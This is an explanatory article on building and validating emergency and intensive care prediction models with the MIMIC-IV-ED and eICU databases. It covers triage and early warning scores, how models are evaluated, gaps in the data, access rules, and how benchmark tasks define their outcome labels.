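# Predicting emergency and intensive care outcomes with the MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU databases: label imbalance, reliability and validity across hospitals

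## Predicting what will happen to emergency and intensive care patients

Clinical prediction models estimate the probability that a patient will have a particular outcome, such as death in hospital or a transfer to intensive care within the next day. Hospitals have used simple models for decades. Researchers now build more elaborate ones with machine learning, in which a computer program uses past records to work out how measurements relate to outcomes. Many of these are built and tested on two public databases. MIMIC-IV-ED holds about 425,000 visits to the emergency department of one Boston hospital, and the eICU Collaborative Research Database holds about 200,000 intensive care stays at 208 US hospitals. A model can do very well on either database and still be unsafe to use in patient care, for reasons that start with the decisions staff have to make.

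### From arrival to a bed

In an emergency department (ED), hospital staff receive unscheduled patients and decide whom to see first, whom to admit and whom to send home. An intensive care unit (ICU) is for patients who need continuous monitoring or organ support, such as a ventilator that breathes for them.

A hypothetical 71-year-old woman comes to an ED with a cough, a fever and some breathlessness. Within minutes a nurse measures her vital signs (pulse, breathing rate, blood pressure, temperature and blood oxygen saturation) and decides how urgently she needs a doctor, which is called triage. When more patients arrive than the staff can see, a patient whom the nurse ranks too low waits while her infection gets worse.

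A doctor later examines her, orders blood tests and a chest X-ray, starts antibiotics and decides whether to send her home, to an ordinary ward or to the ICU. If she goes to a ward, nurses there repeat her vital signs every few hours and call for help if she deteriorates. Most ED patients are not admitted. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) reports that, at the 21 Northern California hospitals studied, an average of 12.3% of ED visits led to a hospital admission and 1.3% to an ICU admission.

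A risk estimate could change this woman's care when the nurse decides how long she can wait, when someone looks for a bed, when ward staff decide how often to check on her, and when a doctor considers sending her home. These are different prediction problems. At triage the staff know her age, her complaint and one set of vital signs; by the next morning they also have laboratory results and a record of how she responded to treatment. Mistakes also differ in how much harm they do, since a needless check on a ward takes a few minutes of a nurse's time and a wrong discharge can kill. Efthimiou, Seo and colleagues (2024) therefore tell researchers, in *Developing clinical prediction models*, to define the patients, outcome, setting, user and decision first.

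### The scores that staff already use

Most US hospitals triage with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale on which level 1 is the most urgent. The Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023) puts its share of US EDs at 94%, while Sax and colleagues give a more cautious "over 70%". The nurse makes four decisions in order:

1. A patient who needs a lifesaving intervention at once, such as help with breathing, gets level 1.
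2. A patient who is likely to deteriorate, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress gets level 2.
3. For everyone else the nurse predicts how many kinds of resource the visit will take. All laboratory tests together count as one resource, and an X-ray counts as another. No resources means level 5, one means level 4, and two or more mean level 3.
4. The nurse then looks at the vital signs again. In an adult, a pulse above 100, a breathing rate above 20 or an oxygen saturation below 92% is a reason to reconsider the level.

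The woman with the cough does not need immediate lifesaving treatment. She will need blood tests, an X-ray and intravenous antibiotics, so she starts at level 3 unless the nurse already thinks she is high-risk. But her pulse is 104 and she is breathing 22 times a minute, so the nurse has to reconsider and use judgement to decide whether to move her up to level 2.

Sax and colleagues tested that judgement by comparing the assigned level with the treatment that followed in 5.3 million adult visits. Nurses assigned level 3 in 61.4% of visits, which does little to separate the patients in the middle. By the researchers' definitions, the level was wrong in 32.2% of visits, too urgent in 28.9% and not urgent enough in 3.3%. Only 65.9% of the patients who went on to need a critical intervention had a level of 1 or 2, which left about a third of them in the middle or at the back of the queue. This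 is a strict standard, because nurses are judged on events that nobody knew about at triage. The study also concerns version 4 of the index, which version 5 has since replaced. After statistical adjustment, Black patients had an 18.5% higher relative risk of undertriage than White patients, which matters for any model that uses the ESI level as an input.

Early warning scores leave less to judgement. Staff give each vital sign more points the further it is from normal, then add up the points. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) describes the version that the National Health Service in England recommends for adults. This version scores six measurements and adds two points if the patient needs supplemental oxygen. A patient with a total of 5 or 6 should get an urgent review by a clinician, and one with 7 or more should get an emergency assessment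 by a team with critical care skills. The invented patient's scores below use the points from the college's chart, *The NEWS scoring system* (2017).

| Measurement | On arrival | Points | Four hours later | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate (per minute) | 22 | 2 | 26 | 3 |
| Oxygen saturation | 94% | 1 | 94% | 1 |
| Supplemental oxygen | No | 0 | Yes | 2 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 108 | 1 | 99 | 2 |
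| Pulse (per minute) | 104 | 1 | 112 | 2 |
| Consciousness | Alert | 0 | Alert | 0 |
| Temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 1 | 38.4 | 1 |
| Total | | 6 | | 11 |

Her oxygen saturation has not changed, but she now needs extra oxygen to maintain it, and the two added points reflect that need. Scores of this kind are probably the most widely used prediction models in medicine. Gerry, Bonnici and colleagues (2020) reviewed 95 articles on them in *Early warning scores for detecting deterioration in adult hospital patients* and estimated that they are used hundreds of millions of times a year. Experts chose the points of the original NEWS by consensus, without fitting them to data, and a total of 6 is not a probability. The Royal College of Physicians calls the score an aid to clinical judgement and tells staff to override it when a patient worries them.

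APACHE IV (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation) is used in the ICU and estimates the probability that a patient will die. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) explain in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database* that it uses physiological measurements, chronic illnesses, treatments and the admission diagnosis from the first 24 hours of an ICU stay. It is mainly used to compare hospitals. If the estimates for all the patients in a unit add up to 100 expected deaths and 80 patients die, the unit has done better than the model predicts for patients that ill. The estimate comes too late to help choose between a ward and the ICU for the woman in the ED, because the data are complete only a day after that choice is made. APACHE IV also gives no estimate for some patients, including burns patients and anyone who stays less than four hours.

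### How a model learns from past records

Whoever fits a model to data starts with a table of past stays. Each stay supplies the inputs, which are the measurements available at the moment of prediction, and a label, which records whether the outcome happened. APACHE IV is a logistic regression, the simplest common way to connect the two. It gives every input a weight and adds up the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

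Here p is the risk estimate, the x's are the inputs and the b's are the weights. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the sum is. Fitting the model means finding the weights that make the recorded labels most probable.

Suppose the search, with only age and breathing rate as inputs, ends with the weighted sum −7 + 0.03 × age + 0.12 × breathing rate (the weights are invented). For a 71-year-old woman who breathes 22 times a minute, the sum is −2.23, so her estimated risk is p = 1 / (1 + e^2.23), or 9.7%. At 26 breaths a minute, it rises to 14.8%. Decision trees and neural networks use more flexible functions than a weighted sum, but they are also fitted to labelled records to turn inputs into a risk estimate.

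A risk estimate affects a patient's care only if someone acts on it, so hospitals often set a threshold and flag every patient whose estimated risk is above it. With a threshold of 10%, this patient is not flagged on arrival but is flagged four hours later.

### Counting right and wrong flags

In a hypothetical example, a hospital applies that threshold to 1,000 ED visits, and 50 of the patients die or enter the ICU within a day.

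| | Outcome happened | Outcome did not happen | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 (true positives) | 95 (false positives) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag, here 855 of 950, or 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the outcome, here 40 of 135, or about 30%, so about seven in ten of the flags a nurse responds to are false alarms.

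Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. If the hospital lowers it to 5%, the model might catch 46 of the 50 patients, six more than before, and raise 240 false alarms, 145 more than before. Its sensitivity would be 92%, its specificity 75% and its positive predictive value 16%. Whether the lower threshold is better depends on what the staff do when a flag appears, so it can't be decided from statistics alone.

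Not every false positive is a mistake in the ordinary sense, although each one counts against the model. *Identifying early-measured variables associated with APACHE IVa providing incorrect in-hospital mortality predictions*, a study of an updated APACHE IV, points out that a patient with a high score may survive because treatment worked.

Researchers who want a single figure that does not depend on a threshold usually report the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate (1 minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under it is the chance that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher risk estimate than a random patient without it. Suppose two patients with the outcome have estimates of 30% and 8%, and three without it have 12%, 5% and 2%, which makes six pairs. The patient at 30% ranks above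 all three of the others, and the patient at 8% ranks above two of them, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random ranking would give 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The AUROC, which many papers call the c statistic, measures discrimination, meaning how well a model ranks patients.

### Why the test needs new records

These figures mean little if they are calculated on the same records used to fit the model's weights. With enough inputs and few enough patients, the model will overfit, which means it will treat coincidences in the data as patterns. For example, if three patients who died happened to arrive on a Tuesday, it may link Tuesday arrivals to death. An overfitted model performs very well on the old records but worse on new ones.

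Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show the size of the effect in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. They used the records of 20,207 trauma patients, 3,089 of whom had died, with four real predictors and ten columns of pure noise. A model fitted to all the records had an AUROC of 0.815. They then fitted models to random samples of between 200 and 10,000 patients and evaluated each one on the same sample it was fitted to. In small samples the AUROC ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, and was on average much too high. The excess shrank as the samples grew. Models fitted to databases with hundreds of thousands of stays can still have this problem, because it depends on the number of patients with the outcome relative to the complexity of the model, and a large database can hold few cases of a rare event.

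Researchers usually fit a model on a training set and measure its performance on a separate test set. *Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation (APACHE) IV* (2006) used data from 110,558 ICU admissions in 2002 and 2003. It fitted the model on 60% of the patients and found an AUROC of 0.88 on the rest.

NEWS reaches the same figure for death within 24 hours of an ED assessment, according to *Efficiency of Early Warning Scores in Adult Emergency Department and Inpatient Populations* (Pospíšil, Friessová and colleagues, 2026), an overview of 21 earlier reviews. The figure drops to 0.77 for death at any time in hospital, and to between 0.70 and 0.75 for ICU admission or death combined, so NEWS can look good or mediocre depending on the outcome being predicted. *Smart emergency care* (Olawade, Da’Costa and colleagues, 2025) gives a range of 0.75 to 0.95 for machine learning models in the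 ED and 0.65 to 0.80 for traditional scores. Those ranges pool studies with different patients and outcomes, so the gap between them is a poor measure of what machine learning adds.

### When is a model safe to use?

A high AUROC on a test set does not show whether the predicted risks match the observed rates, whether they remain useful when the outcome is rare, or whether they hold at another hospital.

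A model can have good discrimination, meaning it ranks patients correctly, but poor calibration, meaning its risk estimates don't match observed frequencies. Halving all five estimates in the example above leaves the AUROC at 0.83, but a patient who had a 30% risk now appears to have 15% and may fall below the threshold. When the APACHE IV team tested 7- and 14-year-old versions of APACHE III on their new patients, both versions ranked patients about as well as before but predicted too many deaths, and the older version overpredicted by more. Researchers often don't check calibration. Gerry and colleagues found that it was assessed in only 13 of 84 validations of early warning scores.

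When an outcome is rare, most of a model's flags can be false alarms. If the model in the table kept its 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity but predicted ICU admission at the Northern California hospitals' rate of 1.3%, it would flag about 109 patients in 1,000 visits. Only about 10 of them would go to the ICU, so nine in ten flags would be false alarms. A test set of 1,000 visits would also contain only 13 patients with the outcome, so correctly flagging one more or one fewer of them would change the measured sensitivity by almost eight percentage points.

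Patients, treatments and record-keeping differ between hospitals. Olawade and colleagues report that laboratory results were missing at rates of 15% to 70% in the studies they reviewed, in patterns that varied between institutions, so a blood test that a model relies on may be unavailable elsewhere. Even a well-established model can make inaccurate predictions in a new setting. *Characteristics and outcomes of patients admitted to adult intensive care units* found that APACHE IV had an AUROC of 0.889 in Hong Kong's public ICUs between 2008 and 2018, slightly better than in its original American test, but overestimated mortality at every level of severity.

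## What MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU contain

The records in MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU limit how thoroughly researchers can check a model for these problems. Both databases contain copies of records that hospital staff and bedside machines made during patient care rather than for research, with names and other identifying details removed. Researchers download them from PhysioNet, a medical data website run from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

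### One emergency department in Boston

MIMIC-IV-ED covers visits to the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital, between 2011 and 2019. The current version, 2.2, dates from January 2023. Its six tables share a number that identifies each stay (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2023, *MIMIC-IV-ED*).

| Table | Contents | Time of recording |
|---|---|---|
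| edstays | Arrival and departure times, gender, race, means of arrival, where the patient went next | Arrival to departure |
| triage | One set of vital signs, pain, triage level (1 to 5), the patient's complaint in free text | At triage; the table has no time column |
| vitalsign | Later vital signs, heart rhythm, pain | Irregular times during the stay |
| medrecon | Medicines the patient was already taking | When staff documented the list |
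| pyxis | Medicines dispensed from the department's automated cabinets | When the cabinet dispensed them |
| diagnosis | Up to nine diagnosis codes | After the patient left the ED |

The 71-year-old woman with the cough would have one row in edstays and one in triage. The triage row would hold her pulse of 104, her breathing rate of 22 and the triage level the nurse chose. Her readings from four hours later would be in vitalsign. Her diagnosis would be in the diagnosis table, but trained coders assign those codes for billing after discharge, so a model meant for use at triage can't use them as inputs.

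Neither table of vital signs has a column for supplemental oxygen, consciousness or the Glasgow Coma Scale, the standard score for how responsive a patient is. NEWS2 needs the first two. The woman's true score after four hours was 11, but a researcher working from the vitalsign table would get 9, because the two points for oxygen would be missing. She would count as an emergency either way, but a patient on oxygen with a true score of 7 would drop to 5 and no longer qualify for an emergency assessment. Unless researchers can fill these gaps from another source, any comparison of a new model with NEWS2 on these tables uses a weakened version of NEWS2.

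The treatment records also have gaps. The cabinets don't dispense the large volumes of fluid that staff use for resuscitation, so a patient in shock can appear to have received none. Johnson and colleagues also warn that staff did not clearly document many interventions, including intubation, in which a doctor puts a breathing tube into the windpipe. These interventions are the most important events for a triage model to predict, and their absence from the records limits which outcomes a researcher can define. The tables also have smaller problems. A medicine that belongs to several drug classes takes up several rows in medrecon (Adderall has three), so counting rows overstates how many medicines a patient takes. To protect privacy, the maintainers kept only numeric vital signs, so any that a nurse entered in words are now blank.

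MIMIC-IV-ED's main table contains 425,087 stays, according to the project's page *The edstays table*. Of these, 158,010 (37%) ended in admission to the hospital, three times the average that Sax and colleagues found in Northern California. Beth Israel Deaconess takes complicated cases, so a model trained on its data learns from unusually ill patients. Only 377 stays, about one in 1,100, ended in death in the department. In another 13,746, the patient left before being seen, walked out later or left against medical advice, and the ED record doesn't include what happened to them afterwards.

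Version 2.2 is smaller than the previous version because the maintainers removed a group of patients, with 22,625 stays, to keep as a private test set. Future releases will also exclude them. A private test set is valuable because nobody can tune a model to it, but this one isn't perfectly private. Earlier versions included these patients, so anyone who downloaded one could have trained a model on them. Results from different versions are also not strictly comparable. In version 1.0, a bug in the departure times made every stay without a hospital admission appear to have lasted minutes or less.

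### Following patients into the hospital

MIMIC-IV-ED has no column for age, no laboratory results and no record of care after admission to the hospital. Researchers get these by linking it to its parent database, *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024), which covers about 365,000 patients who came to the same hospital's ED or ICUs between 2008 and 2022 and includes 94,458 ICU stays. A patient has the same identifying number in both databases, and a second number connects an ED visit to the hospital admission that followed.

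If the woman with the cough went to the ICU that night, a researcher could use the first number to find her age and blood tests, and the second to find her admission and her ICU stay. MIMIC-IV counts consecutive moves within intensive care as one stay because many are only changes of bed. If she left the ICU and came back, she would have two stays. The database does not distinguish between a planned trip to surgery and an unexpected readmission, so the researcher has to decide how to treat repeat stays.

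Dates of death come from hospital records and state death records. The state records are important for predicting survival after discharge. When the maintainers added them in 2022, the number of ICU patients with a date of death rose from 8,223 to 23,844. The maintainers remove dates more than a year after a patient's last discharge, so an empty field usually means that the patient lived for at least a year after that discharge. It can also mean that neither source recorded the death.

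To hide patients' identities, the maintainers of MIMIC-IV-ED shift each patient's dates by a single random amount, to somewhere between 2100 and 2200. The time between one patient's blood tests therefore stays the same, but two patients who appear to arrive on the same day in 2130 may have come years apart. Researchers can't work out, for example, how crowded the department was when a patient arrived, although crowding would affect how long the patient waited. However, MIMIC-IV gives an approximate real period for each patient, such as 2011–2013, which helps researchers who want to train on earlier patients and test on later ones.

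### Intensive care at 208 hospitals

The eICU database comes from a telehealth service that the medical technology company Philips sells to hospitals. Clinicians at a remote centre watch ICU patients' data, alert the staff at the bedside when someone gets worse and give advice. Philips archives the data, and the MIT laboratory and Philips turned part of that archive into a public database. Version 2.0 has 200,859 ICU stays by 139,367 patients in 335 units at 208 hospitals, all from 2014 and 2015. (Papers sometimes confuse these figures. *SurvBench* (2025), a tool for preparing such data, gives the number of hospitals as 335.)

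Pollard and colleagues took one stay for each patient discharged in those two years, then drew a random sample within each hospital so that its share of these first stays in the sample would roughly match its share in the archive. They then added every later stay by the chosen patients, even at a different hospital, so a few people may appear at more than one site. The sample represents Philips's customers rather than American hospitals in general.

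eICU has 31 tables. The central table, patient, records age, admission source, type of unit and whether the patient was alive on leaving the ICU and the hospital. About 9% of stays ended in death before hospital discharge. Unlike MIMIC-IV, eICU doesn't record deaths after discharge, so it can't be used to test a model that predicts survival at one year. Three tables hold the inputs and results of APACHE IV, an established model that new ones can be compared with. However, 64,623 stays, almost a third, have no APACHE IV prediction of hospital death.

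Vital signs come from two sources. Bedside monitors supply one set automatically, which is stored as five-minute medians that no one checks. Nurses enter or confirm the other set, usually every hour. The monitors recorded heart rate in 96% of stays but temperature in only 10%, so a researcher who used only the monitor table would wrongly conclude that few patients had their temperature measured. One table lists medicine orders, which staff usually but not always carried out, and another lists continuous infusions, such as drugs that raise blood pressure.

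For privacy reasons, each hospital is described only by a code number, its region, a range for its number of beds and whether it is a teaching hospital. Some hospitals didn't complete the survey that collected these details, so the number of beds is unknown for 42 hospitals and the region for 26. The 23 hospitals known to have 500 beds or more account for 37% of the stays, while the 46 known to have fewer than 100 beds account for 6%, an average of 274 stays each. At the overall death rate, about 25 patients would have died at each of these small hospitals, too few to test a mortality model precisely at any one of them. Only 13 hospitals are known to be in the Northeast, the region that includes Boston.

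### When a blank is not a "no"

Hospitals differed widely in the types of data they sent to Philips. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2019) note in *eICU Collaborative Research Database* that each type of data reaches the archive only if a unit has the right software connection, or interface. Without it, measurements are missing from the database even if staff took them. Staff typed in some data by hand, and some hospitals entered very little this way. The table below converts Pollard and colleagues' percentages to numbers of hospitals.

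| Type of data | Hospitals with none | Hospitals with data for at least 80% of stays |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory results | 1 | 200 |
| Vital signs from monitors | 2 | 194 |
| Nurses' charting | 1 | 192 |
| Medication orders | 34 | 150 |
| Treatments | 13 | 137 |
| Ventilator settings | 23 | 59 |
| Continuous infusions | 56 | 14 |
| Microbiology | 186 | 0 |

Low figures can be accurate, because many ICU patients never need a ventilator and so have no settings to record. But a hospital with no recorded infusions in two years of intensive care has a gap in its data. If a model uses an infusion of noradrenaline, which raises blood pressure, as a sign of severe illness, this gap will affect its predictions. At the 56 hospitals without infusion records, even patients in severe shock will appear never to have received the drug, and the model will underestimate their risk. Medication orders may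 fill part of the gap, although 34 hospitals have none of those either.

Microbiology data are worse, because staff entered culture results by hand and only 22 of the 208 hospitals have any. A researcher who defines infection by a positive culture would therefore find almost no infections in eICU.

One remedy is to leave out hospitals with poor records. *TWICE* (2026), which tested a model of ICU patients' progress on both MIMIC-IV and eICU, kept a hospital only if at least half of its stays had heart rate readings and at least half had medication orders that named the drug. This left 133 hospitals and excluded 75. The rule is a sensible way to make sure a model gets the inputs it needs, but it means the result applies only to hospitals with fairly complete electronic records. The model would probably have had the most trouble at the excluded hospitals.

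### Two databases that only partly match

Beth Israel Deaconess did not take part in the Philips programme, and *BOLD*, a dataset that combines oxygen measurements from several sources, confirms that the eICU patients are distinct from those in MIMIC-IV. Researchers can therefore train a model on MIMIC-IV's ICU stays and validate it externally on eICU, or do the reverse. Because eICU covers 208 hospitals, they can also train on some of its sites and test on the others. MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database, cannot provide external validation for MIMIC-IV because it comes from the same hospital, and some patients from 2008 to 2012 may be in both under different numbers.

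Researchers cannot fully test an ED triage model on eICU, because everyone in the database has already reached intensive care. Of 1,000 ED visits at the Northern California rate, a database like eICU could contain the 13 that led to the ICU but none of the other 987. Without those 987 visits, researchers cannot count false alarms, so they cannot calculate the specificity or positive predictive value of a model that predicts ICU admission. Selecting eICU patients who came from an ED doesn't help, since the people who were never admitted to the ICU are still missing. The database also has no triage levels.

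A paper that uses both MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU may address two different prediction problems, such as triage in a Boston emergency department and death in the ICUs of 208 hospitals. Good results on the second don't make a model for the first any more trustworthy.

### Other places to test a model

Kansal, Chen and colleagues (2025) released the closest match to MIMIC-IV-ED in *Multimodal Clinical Monitoring in the Emergency Department (MC-MED)*, which covers 118,385 adult visits to Stanford's ED between September 2020 and September 2022. It includes triage vital signs, Emergency Severity Index levels, laboratory results and the outcome of each visit, and adds minute-by-minute vital signs and electrocardiogram tracings. This makes it a plausible external test for a triage model built on Boston data. However, it includes only patients placed in monitored beds, which leaves out many people with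 minor complaints. The researchers also randomly shifted each patient's age by up to two years for privacy, so a model that relies on age gets slightly inaccurate ages.

Europe has several intensive care databases. HiRID has more than 33,000 admissions to one department in Bern, Switzerland (Faltys, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2021, *HiRID, a high time-resolution ICU dataset*). They date from 2008 to 2016, with measurements every two to five minutes. AmsterdamUMCdb has 23,106 adult admissions to intensive care and high-dependency units from 2003 onwards, according to a copy of the project's notes on ecosyste.ms. SICdb, from Salzburg in Austria, has over 27,000 admissions between 2013 and 2021. It includes data on earlier surgery (Rodemund, Kokoefer and colleagues, 2023, *Salzburg Intensive Care database (SICdb), a freely accessible intensive care database*). Each database covers a single centre,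 so if a model fails on one, the cause could be the country, the hospital or the way the hospital keeps records.

NWICU is smaller than eICU but more recent. *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* (2025), which uses nine ICU datasets, reports that NWICU has 28,150 stays at 12 hospitals around Chicago between 2020 and 2022. Researchers can therefore use it to test models on data from several American hospitals after the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, which they can't do with eICU.

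MIMIC-BR, from one hospital in Brazil, would be a more demanding test because the health system differs so much. Steil, Brandão Lima Vanhoz and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care Brazil (MIMIC-BR)*, describe 30,599 adults with at least one ICU admission each. The first release has no ED visits and records only 46 deaths. At eICU's hospital death rate there would be more than 2,700, so most deaths are almost certainly missing, which makes the release unsuitable for testing a mortality model.

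Combining these databases takes work because each has its own names and units. Software called reprodICU, from the Berlin university hospital Charité, converts seven of them, including eICU and MIMIC-IV, to one format with 136 measurements and treatments. CRITICAL, a larger American resource, covers about 400,000 critical care patients from several sites. Luo, Rasmussen and colleagues (2024) say in *Collaborative Resource for Intensive care Translational science, Informatics, Comprehensive Analytics, and Learning* that it also includes data from before and after the ICU stay, but access to it is restricted separately.

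### Who can use the data

MIMIC-IV-ED, MIMIC-IV and eICU are public, but researchers need what PhysioNet calls credentialed access before they can download the files. Applicants give their affiliation, and students and postdoctoral researchers also name their supervisor as a reference. PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* explains that staff check whether the person has a legitimate interest in the data and separately check that they have taken a course on research with human subjects. The researcher then signs an agreement for each database. Users of eICU agree not to share the data or try to identify patients or hospitals, and to release the code behind anything they publish. For HiRID and MIMIC-BR, the contributors also review each proposed study.

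According to MIMIC's guide, staff try to process applications within one to two weeks, but in June 2026 PhysioNet's *2026 News* (2026) warned of "significant delays" after staffing changes. Small demonstration versions of MIMIC-IV-ED and eICU are available without an application for people who only want to see how the tables look.

Some researchers cannot access the databases at all. Since July 2025, PhysioNet has blocked users in China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela from certain datasets under a US Justice Department rule (PhysioNet, *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program*, 2025). This makes it harder for outside researchers to repeat published work.

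The ban on sharing also affects anyone who wants to give patient records to a commercial language model. PhysioNet's *2025 News* (2025) strongly recommends running such models on the researcher's own computers. Researchers may use an online service only if they can verify that it keeps none of the data, does not train on it and lets no employee read it.

### How old the records are

The eICU patients were discharged in 2014 and 2015. The newest visits in MIMIC-IV-ED are from 2019, before COVID-19 and the current version of the Emergency Severity Index. MIMIC-IV now runs to 2022, but its later visits have no triage data because the ED tables end in 2019. American hospitals moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes in October 2015, so the same illness can have different codes within one database, depending on the date.

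In April 2023 Philips (2023) announced an updated eICU database of 200,000 patients, with records from 2020 and 2021, and said that the MIT laboratory would provide access. According to the company's page on its *eICU Research Institute*, the release took place that year. But in late November 2026 PhysioNet listed only version 2.0, which covers the 2014–2015 patients, and the database's *Release notes* also gave that version as the current one. *A Proactive Longitudinal Clinical Agent for ICU Monitoring* (2026) is among the recent papers that still use it. Philips may have shared the newer records with some groups by another route, but researchers who apply through the normal process will get the older ones.

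## Defining the outcome and the moment of prediction

Researchers have to build the label for deterioration from other records, such as transfer times, blood results or billing codes, because neither MIMIC-IV-ED nor eICU has a column for it. They must choose which patients to include, when the model makes its prediction, how far ahead it predicts (the horizon), and what rule turns the later records into a yes or a no. For example, the task might be to predict at triage whether a 71-year-old woman with a cough will enter the ICU within 12 hours. If she goes to a ward first and moves to the ICU after 14 hours, her label is "no", but it would be "yes" with a 24-hour horizon.

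### Three tasks in the emergency department

To compare models on the same task, many researchers use benchmarks, which fix the definitions and test records in advance. A public benchmark built from an early version of MIMIC-IV-ED covers 441,437 visits by adults with a recorded triage level.

| Task | The label is "yes" if the patient | Moment of prediction | Visits | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
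| Hospitalisation | is admitted straight from the ED | Triage | 208,976 | 47.34% |
| Critical outcome | dies in hospital, or enters the ICU within 12 hours | Triage | 26,174 | 5.93% |
| Return visit | comes back within 72 hours of leaving the ED | Departure | 15,299 | 3.47% |

Even the number of hospitalisations depends on the rule used to define them. In the current version of the database, the ED's record of where patients went next shows about 51,000 fewer admissions than the benchmark counts. The maintainers have removed some visits from earlier versions, but too few to explain the gap. The benchmark probably counts every visit linked to a hospital admission, including some for which the ED recorded a different destination.

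The critical outcome uses two time horizons, because the 12-hour limit applies to ICU transfer but not to death. A patient who dies of a new infection three weeks later is therefore labelled critical at triage, while a patient who enters the ICU after 14 hours and survives is not.

A return visit is meant to show that staff sent a patient home too early. The Boston records only show returns to the same ED, so a patient who goes to another hospital, or dies at home, is counted as a successful discharge. The prevalence is also lower than it would be among discharged patients alone, because nearly half of the visits ended in admission and an admitted patient can rarely come back to the ED within three days. If all 15,299 returns followed visits without an admission, the rate among those visits would be 6.6%.

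### Four tasks in intensive care

*Benchmarking machine learning models on multi-centre eICU critical care dataset* (Sheikhalishahi, Balaraman and Osmani, 2020) defines four prediction tasks using data from 73,718 adults with at least 15 records each.

| Task | Moment of prediction | What the model predicts | Patients | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality | After 24 or 48 hours | Death before hospital discharge | 30,680 | 8.4% in the full group |
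| Length of stay | Every hour | Time left in the ICU | 73,389 | Not a yes-or-no outcome |
| Decompensation | Every hour | Death within 24 hours | 55,933 | 6.5% of patients |
| Phenotyping | None, because it classifies the stay | Which of 25 groups of diagnosis codes apply | 49,299 | 0.7% to 24.1% |

The mortality task uses only stays of at least 48 hours, which excludes more than half of the patients, including those who died on the first day. A good result therefore doesn't show that a model can predict the earliest deaths.

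Decompensation usually means that the body can no longer compensate for an illness, but here it means death, so a patient whom staff rescue from shock with a ventilator and drugs counts as never having decompensated. The 6.5% is a share of patients, whereas the model makes a prediction every hour. Each of the 3,664 patients who died can contribute about 24 hours labeled "yes", for a total of roughly 88,000 of the 2.8 million hourly records. At most about 3% of predictions are therefore for a patient who will die within a day.

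### Labelling every hour of a stay

Other early-warning tasks predict the start of a specific problem. For circulatory failure, in which too little blood reaches the organs, *Domain Generalization and Adaptation in Intensive Care with Anchor Regression* uses an 8-hour horizon. A patient is in failure if her lactate is above 2 mmol/l and her mean arterial pressure is below 65 mmHg, or if her lactate is that high and she is receiving treatment to raise her blood pressure. (Lactate builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen.) She counts as stable only if staff have measured both and both are normal without such treatment. The study then labels each hour by these rules:

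1. If the patient is in failure now, the label is missing.
2. If her last event was a failure and another follows within 8 hours, the label is missing, because this is the same episode.
3. If a failure follows within 8 hours and her last event was stable, or she has had no event yet, the label is "yes".
4. If no failure follows within 8 hours but a stable reading does, the label is "no".

An hour that fits none of these rules also has no label. Suppose the woman with the cough spends 36 hours in the ICU and staff measure her lactate four times. She is stable at hour 2, in failure at hour 12, still in failure and on noradrenaline at hour 16, and stable without the drug at hour 30.

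| Hours | What the record shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Stable reading ahead, at hour 2 | No |
| 2–3 | No lactate result in the next 8 hours | Missing |
| 4–11 | Failure ahead, at hour 12 | Yes |
| 12 | In failure now | Missing |
| 13–15 | Same episode continues at hour 16 | Missing |
| 16 | In failure now | Missing |
| 17–21 | No lactate result in the next 8 hours | Missing |
| 22–29 | Stable reading ahead, at hour 30 | No |
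| 30–35 | No further lactate result | Missing |

Half of the patient's hours have no label, so a test of the model ignores them. A model running at her bedside would still estimate her risk in each of those hours, but the test would not measure how good those estimates were. At hour 22 the label is "no", even though she may still be on noradrenaline, because the rule counts only new failures and her next recorded reading is good.

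The rule also makes prevalence depend on how often staff order a lactate test. The figures below come from the same study's counts.

| Database | Patients with at least one labelled hour | Labelled hours that are "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| eICU | 16% | 17.8% |
| AmsterdamUMCdb | 41% | 9.3% |
| MIMIC-IV | 46% | 13.2% |
| HiRID | 74% | 5.2% |
| SICdb | 93% | 3.9% |

Circulatory failure appears more than four times as common in eICU as in Salzburg, but the calculation excludes five in six eICU patients. Some of the difference may be real, though the most likely explanation for much of it is that the American hospitals mostly tested patients they were already worried about.

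Rockenschaub, Hilbert and colleagues (2023), in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, predict the onset of sepsis and acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, within 6 hours. They label the 6 hours before onset "yes". They also label the 6 hours after onset "yes", to penalise models that miss the onset, and label no hours after that. A model can therefore be scored as correct for recognising an illness that has already begun, in hours that the circulatory failure rule would leave out.

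Studies that predict acute kidney injury can also differ in how severe the injury must be to count. Rockenschaub and colleagues count it from stage 1, the mildest of three, and find it in 37.9% of eligible eICU stays and 41.7% of those in MIMIC-IV. The anchor regression study counts only stage 3 and looks 48 hours ahead, which makes 10.2% of labelled hours in eICU and 8.1% in MIMIC-IV positive.

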